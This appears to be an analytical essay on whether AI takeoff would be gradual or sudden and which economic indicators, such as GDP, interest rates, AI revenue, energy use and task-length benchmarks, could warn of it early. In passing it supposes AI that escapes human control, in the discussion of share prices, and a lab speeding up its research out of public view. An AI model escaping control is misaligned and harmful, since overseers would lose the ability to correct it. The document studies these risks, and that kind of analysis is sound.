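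Kokotajlo also describes a world with plenty of warning but little early GDP growth. Everyone can see that AI is making rapid progress, and smaller accidents have frightened people, but robots and driverless cars take years to spread. Growth then goes from 3% to 300% a year without a period of 30% growth in between. Someone who looked only at GDP would call this takeoff sudden, although governments had years to prepare.

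### What has happened since 2021?

Christiano was right to expect enormous investment. In 2021, he thought investors would put trillions of dollars into AI research before takeoff, an outcome Yudkowsky's view nearly ruled out. The five largest cloud computing companies spent roughly $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* cites a projection of $755 billion for 2026. The strongest models also come from some of the best-funded companies, whereas Yudkowsky thought the decisive system could well be an odd prototype built by someone other than the main competitors.

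But revenue has grown much faster than Christiano expected. In 2021 he guessed that OpenAI's Codex, an early coding assistant, might earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double every year. That would be about $320 million a year after five years. Anthropic, which sells a popular coding agent among other things, now earns about 250 times as much.

In 2023, Christiano proposed using AI revenue to test whether takeoff will be sudden or gradual. Suppose a believer in sudden takeoff thinks that AI's yearly revenue just before takeoff could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with equal odds for each tenfold step. Revenue has already reached $150 billion without a takeoff, which rules out outcomes to which the believer gave about 70% probability. If gradual takeoff made such revenue certain, the odds of gradual versus sudden takeoff should have roughly tripled.

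A critic objected that a sudden takeoff implies nothing about how much earlier AI would earn, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how fast a radioactive element decays. The logic is fair, but Yudkowsky did express doubts about AI spending and revenue on this scale, so he deserves to lose some credit.

Yudkowsky did better at predicting what AI could do. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google achieved gold-medal scores that year. Christiano had written that such a result might raise his odds of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

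The medals were weak evidence of new abilities, though. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. AI has since gone far beyond olympiad mathematics, while world output still grows by only about 14% over four years. This combination is closer to what Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo expected.

The lack of faster growth doesn't settle the dispute, however, because it has two explanations. If human-level AI were to arrive in 2030, Christiano's view implies that world output should already be speeding up. He took the lack of a speed-up as a sign that such AI was probably further away, and Kokotajlo took it as a sign that takeoff would be faster. Rapid AI progress since then has made Kokotajlo's reading more plausible, although progress in software is weaker evidence about robots.

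The question is also hard to bet on. Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky should win if growth reached 50% in one year after being below 10% the year before. He acknowledged that the bet would pay out only when the world might be about to end.

### How much notice would a gradual takeoff give?

Even if Christiano is right, GDP might not give four years' warning. Suppose AI output starts at 0.1% of world output, roughly its share of revenue today, and adds directly to everything else, which grows by 3% a year. World growth then depends on how fast AI output multiplies:

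| Year | World growth if AI output triples yearly | World growth if it quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 19% |
| 5 | 16% | 58% |
| 6 | 37% | 142% |
| 7 | 78% | 233% |

Christiano's prediction that world output will double over four years before the first one-year doubling begins holds if AI output grows by a factor of less than about 3.2 a year. If AI output triples every year, world output more than doubles in those four years, but if it quadruples, world output grows by only about 67%.

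In both cases, growth looks almost normal for the first two years. In the slower case, statisticians would report growth above 7% a little over two years before the first one-year doubling began. In the faster case, they would report it about 18 months before. That would be useful warning, but governments often take longer to pass and enforce a major law.

Actual growth in AI output may be near the dividing line. A commenter on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* thinks the output of general AI systems is more than tripling each year. The commenter still expects takeoff to be slower than such a calculation implies, partly because AI and people still need each other's work. That dependence would give GDP more time to show a change.

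### Why the statistics could arrive late

A boom that began in January would first appear in BEA's figures at the end of April, and later revisions could change the estimate substantially. World figures take longer because many countries are slower to publish.

Normal swings in growth cause a longer delay than publication does. Suppose quarterly growth, at an annual rate, typically strays about two percentage points from its average. It would then take roughly 16 quarters to distinguish one extra point of growth from chance, four quarters to distinguish two extra points, and one quarter to distinguish four extra points. GDP would therefore reveal an explosive AI boom much sooner than a mild one.

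Regulation could keep capable AI's effects out of GDP for much longer. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* argues that rules that stop AI from changing medicine or housing probably wouldn't stop researchers from using it to make AI safer. In that case, normal GDP growth could hide AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

The change that matters most might happen inside AI companies. A company with a much better model could use it for its own research before selling it to anyone, perhaps because it feared misuse or wanted to keep its lead. Statisticians would then have no extra sales to count.

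### A company whose research speeds up tenfold

The national accounts count research and software that a company makes for itself as investment. Because these are not sold, statisticians value them at roughly what they cost to make, including researchers' pay and computing. To calculate real growth, statisticians adjust for changes in the price of research, which they estimate largely from the same costs. A breakthrough and a failed project with equal budgets therefore add about the same amount to GDP.

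Take an AI company that sells $20 billion of services a year to households and spends $10 billion on its own research. To keep things simple, it buys nothing from other firms. A new model then lets its researchers get ten times as much done on the same budget:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research budget | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Research completed | 1 | 10 |
| Sales to households | $20 billion | $20 billion |
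| **Company's contribution to GDP** | **$30 billion** | **$30 billion** |
| Research valued at the old cost per result | $10 billion | $100 billion |

GDP doesn't move at all, although the company now does ten years of research every year. Its recorded productivity doesn't change either.

Better accounting would only partly solve this. If statisticians valued the extra research at its old cost, they would add $90 billion, or about 0.3% of US GDP. That is less than the normal revision to a single quarter's annualised growth rate. Ten such companies would add nearly 3%, which would be easy to notice but far too small to look like explosive growth.

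GDP would rise once the company did something new with its research. If it spent an extra $5 billion on American researchers who would otherwise have been unemployed, GDP would rise by $5 billion. Selling better products could have a much larger effect, especially if those products helped other firms produce more. But by then, the company might have used its faster research to build several more generations of AI.

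This example shows only that we can't tell from GDP whether a company's research has sped up tenfold. It doesn't show that the danger would come first. Research that is ten times as fast may still have to wait for chips, experiments or customer data, and most companies would want to start earning money from a better model.

### What could give an earlier signal?

Several other measures could change before GDP does, but each detects something different:

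| Measure | What it would detect | How early | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rates | Investors expecting very fast growth or catastrophe | Up to a decade or more, if investors foresee it | Government borrowing, central banks, data centre construction |
| AI firms' investment | Companies expecting much more demand for AI | One to several years | Fear of losing to a rival, or a bubble |
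| AI revenue | Customers paying for AI | About two or three years in the tripling example | Price changes, or customers spending investors' money |
| Energy use | More machines in operation | Little or no lead | Weather, electric cars, other industries |
| METR's task lengths | AI becoming more capable | Before most firms have adopted it | The choice of tasks and the required success rate |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators, including GDP, and finds no decisive evidence of takeoff. It rates two indicators as strong evidence, three as mild and seven as neutral.

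The two strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of business assets made up of software and research, don't show that AI has changed anything. Both shares were already rising before generative AI. The lab compares recent data with what would be normal if the old trend had stopped in 2010, so an indicator that kept rising at its old rate can count as strong evidence. The lab does this deliberately because it considers lasting trends relevant.

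The lab also averages each indicator over a year. This removes a lot of random variation, but a sudden jump would take up to 12 months to have its full effect on the average.

One of the neutral indicators could be especially useful later. It measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. If machines could make more machines without human help, this share would approach 100%. For now it is flat or slightly falling.

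### Do interest rates show what investors expect?

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so lenders have to offer them more. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish have formalised this argument. They add that people who expect to die also have little reason to save, so real interest rates should rise whether investors expect AI to bring riches or extinction. In a simple version,

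real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + expected growth in consumption

This version assumes that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. Suppose investors were certain that consumption would grow by 2% a year for eight years and then by 30% a year for two. Average growth over the decade would be 7.6%, so the ten-year interest rate would be 5.6 points higher than if growth stayed at 2%, which would be hard to miss.

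A small chance of the same boom would be much harder to detect in interest rates. If investors gave it 10% odds, the ten-year rate would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. A 10% chance of extinction within the decade would add about one percentage point. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy can move rates by that much.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that the real ten-year rate is elevated but within its normal historical range. This suggests that bond investors as a group aren't confident that explosive growth or extinction is coming within ten years, though they could be wrong.

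There are several objections to relying on interest rates:

- Investors may not have thought seriously about advanced AI. If so, low rates only show that they don't expect it.
- Someone who expects extinction can't easily profit from being right. The main benefit would be borrowing money to spend now, and banks limit how much people can borrow.
- People who expect to lose their wages may save more so that they own some capital when it happens. That would push rates down even if everyone expected a boom.
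- Companies borrowing to build data centres can push rates up before anyone knows whether the investment will pay off.

Saving could have a large effect. In Wachter and Wachter's investment model, average growth rises from 2% to 7%, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. Windfall Trust attributes this partly to people saving more because the boom is uncertain. In the same model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by three percentage points.

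Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates because the prospect of riches raises them while the prospect of catastrophe lowers them. Chow and his co-authors find that AI's effect on the extra return from shares is unclear, since AI that escaped control could make shares worthless. Low real interest rates are modest evidence against an imminent takeoff, and high rates would be a reason to investigate why.

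### What AI companies spend and earn

Wachter and Wachter work out what technology companies must believe for their spending to make sense. They assume that a company keeps building data centres until one more would earn no profit. On that assumption, current investment plans imply a 170% rise in productivity in the AI sector.

In the most cautious of the three scenarios, AI grows from about 3% of US GDP to 8% by 2030, and GDP ends up roughly 5% higher. That would add a little over one percentage point a year to growth, which is substantial but far from explosive. The most extreme scenario raises GDP by 58%, but it assumes further jumps in productivity in 2029 and 2030, each with only a 50% chance in the model.

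The calculation could give years of warning because companies have to order chips and buildings before they can use them. But it measures what companies believe, and they may be too optimistic. They might also invest more than they expect to earn back, because falling behind a rival could cost them even more. In either case, the implied boom would be too large.

Revenue is better evidence because customers have to pay. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% higher than in the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). At that pace, revenue would rise 4.4-fold in a year.

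*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* mentions a report that Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was approaching $45 billion in early May. By the end of October it was about $81 billion, according to the company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At that pace, the run rate would grow 3.2-fold in a year, which is the dividing line in the takeoff example.

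If Anthropic's revenue tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in a little over two years and $10 trillion in about four and a half. Growth is much more likely to slow before then. It has already slowed since early 2026, when revenue tripled in a single quarter, and the company warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*.

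Some of this revenue may come from start-ups that are spending their investors' money and would stop if a bubble burst. Some may also come from customers who switched from other AI companies, which adds nothing to the industry's total. But competition could keep revenue low even if AI were extremely useful, and a company's revenue leaves out whatever its best models do for its own researchers.

Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and about half the cost falls before 2031. The total is more than 11 times its yearly revenue at October's rate. These commitments show that the company expects far more demand, and a mistake would be very expensive.

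### Electricity and the length of tasks

Energy use is a good check on claims that factories and robots are multiplying, because machines need power even when statisticians misjudge their output. Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that US electricity generation is growing slightly faster, but total energy use is not growing unusually fast. This fits a boom in data centres better than a boom across the whole economy.

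But energy use rises only once machines are running, so it may give no more warning than GDP. It also might not reflect a large improvement in software. If a new model did ten times as much research with the same chips, neither electricity use nor GDP would change.

METR's task-length measurements would show such an improvement if METR could test the model. The best public models can complete 27-hour tasks with a 50% success rate. If the task length at that success rate kept doubling at its recent pace, it would reach a month of full-time work in less than ten months and a year's work in under two years.

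This is probably the earliest of the five signals, since a model has to be capable before anyone can put it to serious use. It is also the least directly related to GDP. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a system that fails half the time may need a person to check everything it does. An AI could also become dangerous through skill at persuasion, which software tasks don't test. METR warns that the abilities it tracks are becoming harder to measure, so the signal may become less reliable as it becomes more important.
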